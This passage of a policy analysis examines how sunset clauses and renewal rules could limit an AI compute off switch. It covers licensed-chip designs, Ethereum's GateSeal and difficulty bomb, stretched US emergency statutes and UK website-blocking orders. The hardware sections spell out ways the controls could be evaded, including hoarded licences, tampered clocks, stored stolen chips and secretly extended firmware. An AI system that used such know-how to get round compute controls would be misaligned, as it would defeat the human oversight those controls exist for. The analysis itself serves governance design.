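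Control of the renewing body explains more. Bukele's party, the Unionists and most British governments had majorities that could pass any renewal they wanted, and an American president can renew an emergency declaration without a majority. In Canada the government wanted the powers but lacked the votes. The votes to renew Section 702 were also lacking in June 2026, when too many members of the president's own party joined the opposition.

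The Coronavirus Act is an exception to that pattern, because a government with a large majority let it lapse. A similar case is the British power to detain terrorist suspects for up to 28 days without charge, which also needed yearly renewal. Labour governments renewed it, but the coalition that replaced them let it lapse in January 2011, and the limit fell to 14 days. In both cases the government no longer wanted the power. A sunset clause lets a new government drop a power by doing nothing, which is politically easier than repealing a security law, but it does not restrain a government that wants to keep the power.

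That leaves only two modern cases, Canada's powers and Section 702, in which a deadline ended a power that the executive was trying to keep. Both are well known partly because they are unusual, and Canada's power later came back. There is too little evidence to estimate how often deadlines succeed, but it suggests that a body the holder of the power cannot command should decide whether to renew it.

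Buterin's soft pause does badly on this test because the bodies that hold the keys would also decide when a pause ends. To extend an emergency, an American president at least has to sign a notice every year and give a reason.

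## Expiry built into AI chips and keys

A parliament can extend an emergency power by passing another law, as Scotland's did in 2021. A sunset clause on an AI off switch might be harder to extend if it were built into hardware, because nobody can amend a finished chip. But most published designs have the same flaw as Buterin's soft pause, which is that the owner's permission to compute expires while the authority's power to withhold it does not.

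### How a licensed chip works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, spread across its surface. Each block controls something the chip can't work without, such as a switch that sends data left or right. A block goes through these steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
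2. The chip's owner collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the holder of the authorization key.
3. If the key holder approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip can't compute properly until a new licence arrives.

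The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because that licence works only with a number the block will almost certainly never repeat. Thousands of blocks make the chip harder to unlock by physical tampering, since an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

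The allowance is a quantity of work rather than a number of days. If the key holder stopped signing, a busy chip would soon stop, but an idle one could keep its allowance for as long as it stayed switched on. A small allowance lets a pause begin quickly, while a large one lets chips keep working when a network connection fails. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication.

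### Offline licensing

Petrie's blocks must send out a nonce before they can receive a licence. Offline licensing, an older idea, lets the key holder write a licence without hearing from the chip first. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. Each licence names one device and carries a serial number, so nobody can use it twice or on another chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the licence can arrive on a physical drive, so the chip needs no internet connection.

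An example licence in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last about a week. But because the licence doesn't depend on a fresh nonce, an owner could save up several licences and keep a chip running through a pause. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. The nonce design makes saving harder, but each chip must send about 10 kilobytes of data with its requests. This may worry operators who keep their data centres' machines off the internet to protect secrets.

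Newer papers propose different limits and different consequences when they run out. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a licence for a particular AI model with a computing budget and a time window, and the device halts when either runs out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) allows for a chip that slows down instead of stopping. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 percent of its performance. If every AI chip worked this way, refusing to renew licences would cut computing by 99 percent, the top of Buterin's range, without shutting any machine down completely.

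### What exists today

Some of the technology needed for built-in expiry is already on sale. According to Nvidia documentation quoted by Petrie in 2024, the H100 checks the signature on its firmware (the basic software built into a device) before starting and blocks any return to older versions. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

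A secure off switch is much further away. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and classed built-in off switches as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari rated control of training runs by several key holders as speculative. That mechanism is the closest of the 20 to Buterin's three signatures.

Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Buterin was considering a world in which superintelligent AI might arrive around 2030, so the switch could easily come too late. Each year of delay also adds to the number of chips outside the scheme.

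Firmware would be faster, and in 2024 Petrie thought a firmware version could reach both new chips and those already sold within a year. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes firmware licences as very unlikely to be secure against states, and suggests adding safeguards such as security cameras. New hardware might not be enough either, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved.

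### Two opposite defaults

All of these designs are fail-closed, except those that only slow the chip down. Engineers choose this default because the owner controls what reaches the chip. An owner could block a stop command, but can't forge a licence that the key holder refuses to sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls expiring licences the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

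The expiry date on a licence therefore strengthens the authority, because the owner can no longer use the chip if the authority does nothing. A sunset on an off switch would need the opposite default, with chips able to run without a licence after a certain date.

If a treaty tried to end the scheme by having the key holders destroy their keys in front of witnesses, nobody could sign another licence and every fail-closed chip in the scheme would stop for good. Petrie lists the destruction of all keys as an attack and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Those backups would also make it hard to prove that anyone had given up a key.

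Publishing the private keys would end the control, since owners could then sign their own licences. A final licence with no limit would also end it, if the chips accepted one. But both methods require the key holders to act, so they could keep their power by doing nothing.

Petrie and colleagues propose a design with the right default, in which commitments lapse unless renewed. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can check what the chip is doing and enforce rules. Owners could use it to make a binding promise, such as not to train models above a certain size for a year, which they couldn't revoke during that year. The participants could agree to renew early, so that a refusal would give the others some warning. But owners must volunteer, and a country that expected to win an AI race might never make the commitment,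 or might let it lapse at the worst moment.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a device whose licence expires could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. The ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, would always allow certain uses, such as small clusters of chips or approved AI models. During a pause, hospitals could keep using approved models while the development of new ones stopped. This would make a pause less harmful, but perhaps also easier to prolong, because fewer people would demand its end. Engineers also couldn't reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because owners could avoid installing the correction.

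### Three clocks

An off switch needs three separate time limits. The periods in this table are only examples.

| Clock | Example | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Term of a licence | One week | The chip stops |
| Longest permitted pause | Two years | The chip runs again, though the authority still exists |
| Life of the authority | Ten years | The chip never needs a licence again |

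Buterin's mechanism has only the first of these, so nothing in it ends a pause.

A chip could enforce a two-year limit on pauses by counting the time since its last licence and running without one after that. But it can't distinguish between a licence the key holders refused and one nobody requested, so a thief could store stolen chips for two years and then use them.

The key holders could also evade the limit by signing a one-day licence every 23 months, which would restart the count. Ackerman closed a similar loophole in emergency votes by making the voting threshold fall only gradually after an emergency lapsed. A chip could prevent the key holders' trick by adding up all its unlicensed days over several years, so that a one-day licence wouldn't reset the total, though this wouldn't prevent the thief's trick.

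### An end date fixed at manufacture

The most direct way to make the authority expire is to build an end date into each chip. The manufacturer could wire 1 January 2037 into a circuit that nobody can change, and the chip would stop requiring licences on that day. Legislators could not later vote to change the date, as they can with a statute.

However, the chip would need a way to track the date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the features a guarantee processor should ideally have. An owner might slow this clock to make a weekly licence last longer, or speed it up to make a restriction expire sooner. The clock also needs power while the chip is in storage.

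A chip could instead receive the date in a signed message from outside. Whoever signs the date then decides when the authority ends. If the key holders signed it themselves, they could keep sending dates in 2036 and the authority would never expire.

Chip replacement is also a problem. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, so owners would scrap most of them long before a ten-year end date. If each chip's end date fell ten years after its manufacture, the authority would last as long as factories kept making such chips. The law requiring licensed chips would therefore need its own sunset clause, which legislators could extend. The built-in date would still prevent any extension from applying to chips already sold.

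The same date could limit a pause only if everyone knew in advance when the pause would begin. For a standby power, nobody does.

### A counter of accepted signatures

A chip with a counter would not need to track the date. In one variant of Petrie's design, a block permanently changes a switch called an antifuse each time it uses a licence, to prevent the licence from being reused. About 2,000 antifuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. A block that ran out of antifuses could accept no more licences, so it would fail closed.

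Engineers could reverse the default by making the licence requirement expire. A chip might need no further licences after accepting 520 weekly ones, or ten years' worth. But it would accept none during a pause, so the counter would stop and couldn't limit the pause's length. A two-year pause would extend the authority from year ten to year twelve, and a permanent pause would extend it indefinitely.

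The key holders could also slow the counter without declaring a pause. If they switched from weekly to monthly licences, 520 licences would last 43 years. A counter that added up the length of each licence would prevent this, but it would still stop whenever the key holders stopped signing. Such a counter needs no trusted clock, but it relies on the key holders to keep issuing licences on schedule.

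### Release codes

Before the scheme began, the key holders could deposit a release code with custodians, perhaps courts or central banks in several countries. If a pause lasted longer than two years, or the authority's term ended, the custodians would publish the code and owners would enter it into their chips.

An ordinary licence signed in advance wouldn't work as a release code in Petrie's 2025 design, because it would have to match a nonce that doesn't exist yet. The chips would need a separate circuit to recognise the release code. The code for ending a pause would have to differ from the one for ending the whole authority. Each new pause would also need a new code, because the custodians can't withdraw a code once they have published it.

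To avoid relying on one custodian, nine could each hold a share of the code, with any five able to reconstruct it. It would then take five dishonest custodians to release the chips early, or five uncooperative ones to keep them locked.

Release codes don't require a clock in the chip, because the custodians can keep track of the date. The codes seem the most practical way to limit a pause, since people can judge things a chip can't, such as whether the key holders have really refused to sign. But custodians could give in to pressure from governments that want the pause to continue. A built-in expiry date would be a firmer limit on how long the authority itself lasts, if engineers could solve the clock problem.

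### GateSeal and the difficulty bomb

Two pieces of software on the Ethereum blockchain show how much depends on the default. The first, GateSeal, protects Lido, a service where people pool their ether (Ethereum's currency) to earn rewards for helping to secure the network. Holders of Lido's voting tokens can pause withdrawals if somebody finds a flaw, but a vote takes days, so GateSeal lets a small committee pause them immediately.

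The first GateSeal, from 2023, could pause withdrawals for six days, after which they would resume automatically. The committee could use it only once, and it expired after about a year even if unused. The committee couldn't extend the pause or the expiry date. If the token holders wanted a replacement, they had to vote for one.

GateSeal therefore has the two clocks that the soft pause lacks, and both are fail-open. People other than those who use the power also decide whether to renew it, which the record of emergency declarations suggests is important. But the limits bind only the committee, since the token holders can still vote for a longer pause. GateSeal also has an advantage over a chip, because it runs on Ethereum and can read the time from the blockchain, where thousands of computers check it.

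Ethereum's difficulty bomb had the opposite default. Until 2022, computers known as miners secured the network by solving puzzles, but the developers planned to replace mining with a different system. To push everyone towards the new system, they added code in 2015 that would make the puzzles harder and harder until the network became too slow to use. By October 2017, the time between new blocks of transactions had roughly doubled, to about 30 seconds.

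But the new system wasn't ready, so the developers released an update that postponed the bomb, and the people running the network installed it. They postponed it five more times before the switch happened in September 2022. The bomb may have helped keep people upgrading their software, but it didn't work as a deadline because the people it was supposed to hurry could postpone it.

When a GateSeal expires, the committee loses a power and Lido's users can still withdraw their money. The difficulty bomb threatened everyone who used the network, so they had good reason to accept an update that delayed it. Owners of licensed chips facing a shutdown would likewise probably install whatever firmware the authority offered, even with stricter terms.

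### One signature or many

Even an authority with a firm end date could do a lot of damage if it could choose whose chips to stop. Petrie's licences would allow that choice, because each one is issued in response to a nonce from a particular owner, and offline licences identify the device itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator could cut off a chip that its owner had moved to a prohibited country.

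*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a milder arrangement, in which a few of the owner's chips approve the licences. An outside verifier could see what had been approved but couldn't refuse it. This would help expose violations of an agreement but wouldn't give anyone an off switch.

Buterin's single signature for all devices keeps the off switch but prevents anyone from using it on only some of them. However, a signature that works in every chip can't be tied to each chip's own nonce, so the chip needs another way to reject last month's signature. If it checks the date, it needs a trusted clock even for the weekly licence. If it only checks that it hasn't used the signature before, a warehouse of new chips could keep running during a two-year pause by using two years' worth of old signatures.

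As a possible compromise, owners could put their nonces on a shared list each week, and the key holders could sign the whole list at once. Each chip would check that its nonce was on the list. The chips would not need a clock, but whoever compiled the list could leave a company out.

Firmware updates could also bring back exemptions. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer, or a government that could give it orders, would in effect have a master key, because it could release an update that made military chips accept a second key. The 2025 design avoids this by wiring the public key into the circuit, but then a stolen key could not be replaced in chips already sold.

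The guarantee processor would block the chip unless its own firmware was updated regularly, perhaps every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a set of major states or blocs approve each new version unanimously, while a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the current one. A single state then couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, which matters most if that state has secretly found a way to keep its own chips running.

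But if too few states are needed to grant an extension, a small group might agree to stricter firmware in public and secretly extend the old version for their own data centres. Their chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Majority voting on the rules themselves has another weakness, because a majority could use a rule that applies to everyone to target one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that country uses.

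Separate keys create a similar problem. Petrie recommends a different authorization key for each batch of chips, so that a thief who stole one key could unlock only some of them. This is sensible security, but if a whole batch goes to one country, its key can be used to stop only that country's chips.

Manufacturers could reduce this danger by mixing the batches. If every buyer got 5 percent of its chips from each of 20 batches, refusing to sign for one batch would cut every buyer's licensed computing by 5 percent, and refusing to sign for 18 would cut it by 90 percent. The key holders could then decide how much computing to pause without singling out particular buyers, at least until buyers traded chips among themselves. A treaty that promised equal treatment would therefore have to specify who signs the firmware and how factories assign the keys, as well as who signs the weekly licence.

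## Limits on purpose and how they are stretched

A chip can check a signature or count its own operations, but it can't detect why the key holders have stopped signing. If a treaty let them pause AI computing only to prevent a catastrophe, the chips couldn't enforce that limit, and people would have to decide what the treaty's words covered. American emergency laws show how people tend to make such decisions.

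### The parts of a mandate

Suppose again that an energy minister may close petrol stations during a fuel shortage, to save fuel for ambulances and food deliveries. The shortage is the trigger, and saving fuel for essential vehicles is the purpose. Closing is the permitted action, petrol stations are the target, and the minister is the user. If the law leaves any one of these parts vague, the power can be stretched. If it doesn't define a shortage, the minister could declare one in most months. If it permits "any necessary measures", the minister can ration electricity as well.

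| Limit | Wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "unusual and extraordinary threat", mainly from abroad (International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977) | A president applied it to "large and persistent" trade deficits |
| Purpose | "National defense" (Defense Production Act, 1950) | It covered baby formula under one president and coal plants under the next |
| Permitted action | To "regulate" imports (International Emergency Economic Powers Act) | The Supreme Court ruled that this does not include tariffs |
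| Target | Those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks (force authorization, 2001) | Presidents applied it to groups that did not exist in 2001 |
| User | The president, who may delegate (Defense Production Act) | The energy and interior secretaries gained new authority in 2026 |

Only the limit on the permitted action held. Outsiders can easily see whether a president has taxed imports, but it is much harder to show that a gas pipeline has nothing to do with national defence, particularly when the law leaves that judgment to the president.

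### War on groups that did not exist in 2001

Congress passed the authorization for the use of military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It let the president use force against the nations, organizations or people that "he determines" had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did. According to Human Rights First, Congress had refused the executive's request for broader authority to fight other terrorist groups. Congress therefore meant to limit who could be targeted, but the words "he determines" let the president decide who met the criteria.

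The government first applied the authorization to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, then to their "associated forces", meaning groups that had joined the fight on their side. Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* points out that this phrase appears nowhere in the authorization. It attributes the theory to the Obama administration, though the Bush administration had already used the phrase in 2004 to define whom it could detain. In 2014 the Obama administration added ISIS, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. By then al-Qaeda had disowned ISIS and the two were fighting each other in Syria, so the government was relying on their past ties.

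Before that campaign, according to the Congressional Research Service, officials had described the authorization as mainly covering the war in Afghanistan, with a higher threat standard for using force elsewhere. The government's *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework* for 2019 lists ISIS, al-Shabaab in Somalia and several regional branches of al-Qaeda. The United States used force that year against every group on the list except al-Qaeda's North African branch. Krass (2023), the Defense Department's general counsel, told Congress that the authorization was also the basis for holding detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

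There is a reasonable defence of this. Terrorist groups split, merge and change their names, and a list frozen in 2001 would let al-Qaeda escape the law by calling itself something else. Congress also kept paying for the operations and used the phrase "associated forces" in a 2011 detention law. But a test based on continuity of leaders and members would have covered a renamed al-Qaeda without covering every group that had once been connected to it.

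The courts never settled whether the authorization covered the war against ISIS. In 2016 an army captain, Nathan Smith, asked a federal court to rule that it did not. The judge dismissed the case without deciding the question, partly because Smith had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue.

### Secret searches in drug cases

When police search a home, they normally have to tell the occupant. Section 213 of the Patriot Act lets a judge delay that notice, so agents can enter secretly and reveal the search weeks later. The Justice Department argued that it needed this power to investigate "without tipping off terrorists", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's Mark Jaycox told VICE News that officials had said a clause restricting the power to terrorism was unnecessary because the police would not abuse the power. Congress left such a clause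 out and gave Section 213 no end date.

Congress later required yearly statistics. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* gives these figures for the year ending September 2014.

| Type of crime | Warrants requested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 5,982 | 78% |
| Fraud | 408 | 5% |
| Sex offences | 261 | 3% |
| Fugitives and escapes | 172 | 2% |
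| Extortion and racketeering | 146 | 2% |
| Weapons | 117 | 2% |
| Terrorism | 28 | 0.4% |
| Other or unknown | 513 | 7% |
| Total | 7,627 | 100% |

Judges refused 26 of these requests. By 2023 the total had reached 16,987, and drug cases still made up 72 percent, according to the courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

EFF contrasted 47 secret searches in the first year and a half after September 11 with 11,129 requests in 2013, and concluded that an exceptional power had become an everyday tool. But the 2013 figure combines 6,480 warrants with 4,649 extensions of earlier ones, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. More importantly, the law professor Orin Kerr thinks the count also includes warrants for reading emails and tracking cars, which investigators used to do without a warrant, as he explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the EFF -- and then others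 -- probably misunderstood the numbers*. If so, some of the growth reflects stronger privacy protection. Jonathan Witmer-Rich also concluded that the figures don't show how often agents secretly enter homes, although he argues in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* that covert searching in its current form is presumptively unconstitutional.

Kerr's objection weakens the claim about growth more than the finding about which crimes the requests involved. Requests in drug cases outnumbered those in terrorism cases by more than 200 to one. The terrorism figure may be low partly because agents can also get secret search orders from the surveillance court, and this count excludes those orders.

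Section 213 covered all federal crimes, so investigators could use it against drug dealers without stretching its wording. By contrast, the government had to reinterpret the word "relevant" in Section 215 before it could collect phone records in bulk. In 2005 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, openly praised Section 213 as a tool against both terrorism and "serious criminal conduct". During the debate, officials had encouraged people to expect that it would be used only against terrorism, but a judge deciding on a warrant had no reason to enforce that expectation.

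### National defence, baby formula and AI

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, with seven sets of powers. In 1953 it let four of them expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four covered requisitioning property, controlling prices and wages, settling labour disputes and restricting consumer and property loans. The government could still make companies put defence orders first and pay them to expand production. With the price and wage powers gone, President Nixon relied on a different statute when he froze prices and wages in 1971.

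The purpose of the Defense Production Act has been much easier to expand. Congress widened the definition of national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. President Biden used the act to speed up the supply of baby formula in 2022. His administration also used it to invest in clean energy technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* notes.

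President Trump has used the Defense Production Act for fossil fuels. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal plants. Some October announcements featured Republican candidates in contested elections. To justify such spending, the president signs a finding that, for example, gas capacity is critical to defence operations. Such a finding is hard to disprove because military bases need energy. But almost everything in an industrial economy could pass the same test, so the national defence requirement does little to restrict what the money may buy.

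In October 2023, Biden also applied the Defense Production Act to AI. His executive order used the act's information-gathering power to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government had therefore got its first reporting rules for advanced AI from a Korean War statute, without a vote in Congress on whether to regulate AI. However, AI has obvious military uses, and requiring a report is far milder than closing a data centre.

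Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, with lapses in 1990–91 and late 2025. In December 2025 it used the annual defence bill to move the end date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The report also describes a House bill that would extend the act by five more years. The Energy Department was still announcing projects under the act in October.

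That bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains a better kind of limit. The government could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for only one year. The president could extend this by up to 180 days, but only after reporting to Congress that the extension was essential, and could not delegate that decision. If a president used the act to ration AI chips, everyone could see when the year ended and whether the president had personally approved the extension.

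### Tariffs under an emergency statute

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency "investigate", "regulate" or "prohibit" transactions involving foreign property, among other actions. Presidents had mostly used it for sanctions, but in 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs, citing illegal drugs in one set of orders and trade deficits in another. The tariffs covered nearly all trading partners and changed quickly. In April he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent in less than a week, and to 125 percent the next day.

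In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The act lists nine things a president may do, and imposing duties is not among them. The government could not name any statute in which "regulate" includes the power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, cannot tax it. If "regulate" did include taxing, the act would also authorize taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

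The government replied that the act lets a president ban imports, so it must also allow the milder step of taxing them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted this argument in his dissent. It has some force, because a business would usually prefer a 10 percent tariff to a ban. But a tariff brings in money, which gives the government a reason to keep it after the emergency ends. The majority held that raising revenue makes a tariff different in kind from the actions the act lists. By the same reasoning, a power to stop AI chips would not include a power to sell permission to run them.

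The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were a genuine emergency, a judgment the government argued no court could review. The standard for declaring an emergency therefore remained as loose as before.

### Clear statements and major questions

Courts sometimes apply a clear-statement rule, presuming that a legislature has not granted a particular kind of power unless it did so plainly. The major questions doctrine applies this presumption when the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court has used it against two Covid emergency measures, a vaccine rule covering 84 million Americans and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

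The government argued that emergency statutes should be exempt, since their purpose is to give officials discretion when something unforeseen happens. Roberts rejected this, saying that a law about major problems does not necessarily grant every major power. He quoted a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Congress had delegated tariff powers before, but in explicit terms and usually with caps, time limits or a required investigation.

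Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of Roberts's opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Gorsuch pointed out that those of the three who had heard the earlier cases had read similarly broad language generously. The dissenters had supported the doctrine in earlier cases but would not apply it here. The doctrine's effect therefore depends on which judges hear the case, which makes it an unreliable safeguard for anyone drafting a new power. A legislature that doesn't want a power used for taxation would do better to prohibit that in the text.

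The ruling also came late. The first tariffs took effect in February 2025, and two courts ruled against them that May. Both rulings were on hold during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying for almost nine more months. The disputed tariffs lasted just over a year, about as long as the shorter version of Buterin's soft pause. If a court took that long to rule on an unlawful pause, the pause might end before the ruling.

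Even so, the decision removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* notes. Trump responded the same day with a 10 percent tariff on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The president could still tax imports from most of the world, but he now had to use a law with a ceiling and a deadline. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that domestic law has to do more to restrain such tariffs because the World Trade Organization's rules no longer reliably do so.

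### The case for a broad mandate

Legislators can't foresee every emergency. If a law let an authority stop only the training of new AI models, it would be useless against a dangerous model that was already trained and running in thousands of copies. Officials facing that danger might ignore the law altogether, including its time limits and reporting rules.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills as a strike was about to stop production. The Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property at the time, but the government considered the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis and did not use it. After September 11, the Bush administration similarly bypassed the surveillance court.

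The steel case also shows that a narrow law can help courts check a president. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in less than two months, and the government returned the mills. A broader statute might have made the seizure legal. The surveillance programme, by contrast, ran for years before any court supervised it, largely because it was secret. The argument for broad laws is therefore weaker when people can see the power being used, and a worldwide AI pause would be hard to hide.

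A law can also allow action for a wide range of causes while strictly limiting what that action can be. Section 122 roughly does this. Its trigger, "large and serious" payments deficits, is fairly loose, but it limits the size and length of the tariff. An AI mandate could likewise cover dangers nobody has thought of yet while permitting only a complete pause of limited length. Buterin's single signature for all devices would reinforce such a limit.

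Another answer is a short list of permitted actions that the legislature can quickly amend. Congress can act quickly, as it did in 2001 when it authorized a war in three days. But that speed would help little if officials could stretch the existing list instead of asking for an amendment. In February 2015, President Obama asked Congress for a new authorization against ISIS, with a three-year limit. Congress never passed one, and the war continued under the 2001 authorization. Members had little reason to take a difficult vote when the operations would go ahead anyway.

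The list would work only if it stated that anything not on it is forbidden, and if affected companies could quickly enforce that in court. A frightened legislature might still add too much, so each addition should name one action and expire within weeks unless the legislature approves it again. Even three days could be too slow for an AI system that spreads in hours, so the most urgent action would have to be on the list from the start. Amendments could then cover what the authorities need once the chips have stopped.

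## Internet blocking and shutdown systems

The officials in these cases had to stretch the words of a law. Putting an internet filter to a new use can be even easier, because the equipment is already in place. Governments and courts have used such filters for more than twenty years, so their record is a useful guide to how people might use a switch built into AI chips.

### How a block works

When someone opens a website, the computer first asks the internet provider for the site's numerical address, known as an IP address. The provider looks it up in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). The computer then contacts that address and requests a particular page.

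The High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014), a ruling on websites selling fake watches and pens, describes three ways an internet provider can block a site. The provider can remove the site from its domain name directory, which is the easiest block to get around. It can tell its routers to discard anything sent to the site's address, but that also cuts off any other site at the same address. Or it can inspect the traffic and stop only requests for listed pages.

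All these methods work from a list. Once the system is running, its operator can block a pirated film the same way as an image of child abuse, by adding an entry to the list.

In a shutdown, an official orders network operators to stop mobile data, or all internet service, in an area. The operators already control their networks, so the state mainly has to decide who may give the order and who at each company will receive it. After that, the government needs little more than a letter to order another shutdown, however much it harms everyone else.

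### Cleanfeed and Newzbin2

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block images of child sexual abuse. A charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, compiles the list of pages to block and updates it twice a day. Cleanfeed first checks whether a request is going to an address that hosts a listed page, and inspects the request more closely only if it is.

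In 2011 six film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same system against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. A court had already ruled against an almost identical site, but Newzbin2 operated from abroad. The studios relied on a provision that had been law since 2003 but that nobody had used in this way (Meale, 2011, *NewzBin2*). BT warned that many similar requests would follow. Mr Justice Arnold disagreed, because applications took so much effort and money that he expected rights-holders to make them only against the worst offenders.

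Arnold granted the order, calling it "narrow and targeted" and its cost to BT "modest and proportionate" (quoted in IPKat's *Son of NewzBin*, 2011). The final terms, printed in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), allowed BT to comply by using Cleanfeed.

BT had paid a six-figure sum for Cleanfeed and estimated that adding Newzbin2 would cost £5,000, at most 5 percent of that sum, plus £100 for each update. In the 2014 case, Arnold observed that providers already had the necessary technology and had bought much of it to block child abuse images or offer parental controls. The UK Supreme Court made a similar point in 2018, according to Wiggin's *Cartier v BT*, but ruled that trade mark owners must pay the extra cost of each order.

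### From films to medicines

By October 2014 the High Court had ordered blocks on 41 websites at the request of film studios, record companies and football's Premier League, and applications to block another 36 were pending. Arnold did not consider this an overwhelming number. TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Site Blocking Requests Have Stopped, For Now* reported that film and music companies had later stopped applying, but they have since resumed. ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of sites, or thousands including copies.

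The 2014 case extended blocking to counterfeit goods. No statute provided for this, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. The number of infringing websites worried him, as the owner of Cartier and Montblanc had confirmed about 46,000. After a submission from the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, he therefore added a sunset clause, provisionally of two years. He also required the page shown to customers who try to visit a blocked site to name the company that obtained the order and tell customers that they could challenge it.

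The sunset has a weakness, because an order can continue without a judge's approval if the providers consent. The providers had not opposed a copyright order since 2011, so they were unlikely to insist on a hearing.

In October 2025 the High Court ordered blocks on four websites selling fake versions of weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. Mr Justice Mellor gave his reasons seven months later in *Novo Nordisk A/S & Anor v British Telecommunications & Ors* (2026), and accepted that any civil or criminal wrongdoing could justify a block. The case for extending blocking orders this far was strong. CMS's *Pulling no punches* reports that American data linked fake semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, to ten deaths, and that the British medicines regulator had failed to get the sites taken down.

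Each of these steps came with a public judgment that opponents could criticise, so this was not function creep in Koops's sense. But in June 2026 the court also let the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, choose further targets. According to the law firm Matheson, the company may now test websites against confidential criteria and tell six providers to block them without a new court order. In May, film studios had won a six-month order covering future piracy services that meet set criteria, and they must report to the court on how they have used it.

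These orders remove much of the expense that Arnold had counted on to prevent a flood of applications. An unopposed application had cost the film studios about £14,000 per website. The new procedure also removes a check on mistakes. Novo Nordisk's witness had wrongly told the court that no other company could lawfully sell medicines containing liraglutide, an older drug, in Britain or the EU, when several companies had already launched their own versions. Novo Nordisk corrected the error itself after seeing a draft of the judgment, and the error did not change the outcome for the four websites. But a company that applies its own secret criteria could block a lawful seller because of a similar mistake.

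### Russia's blacklist

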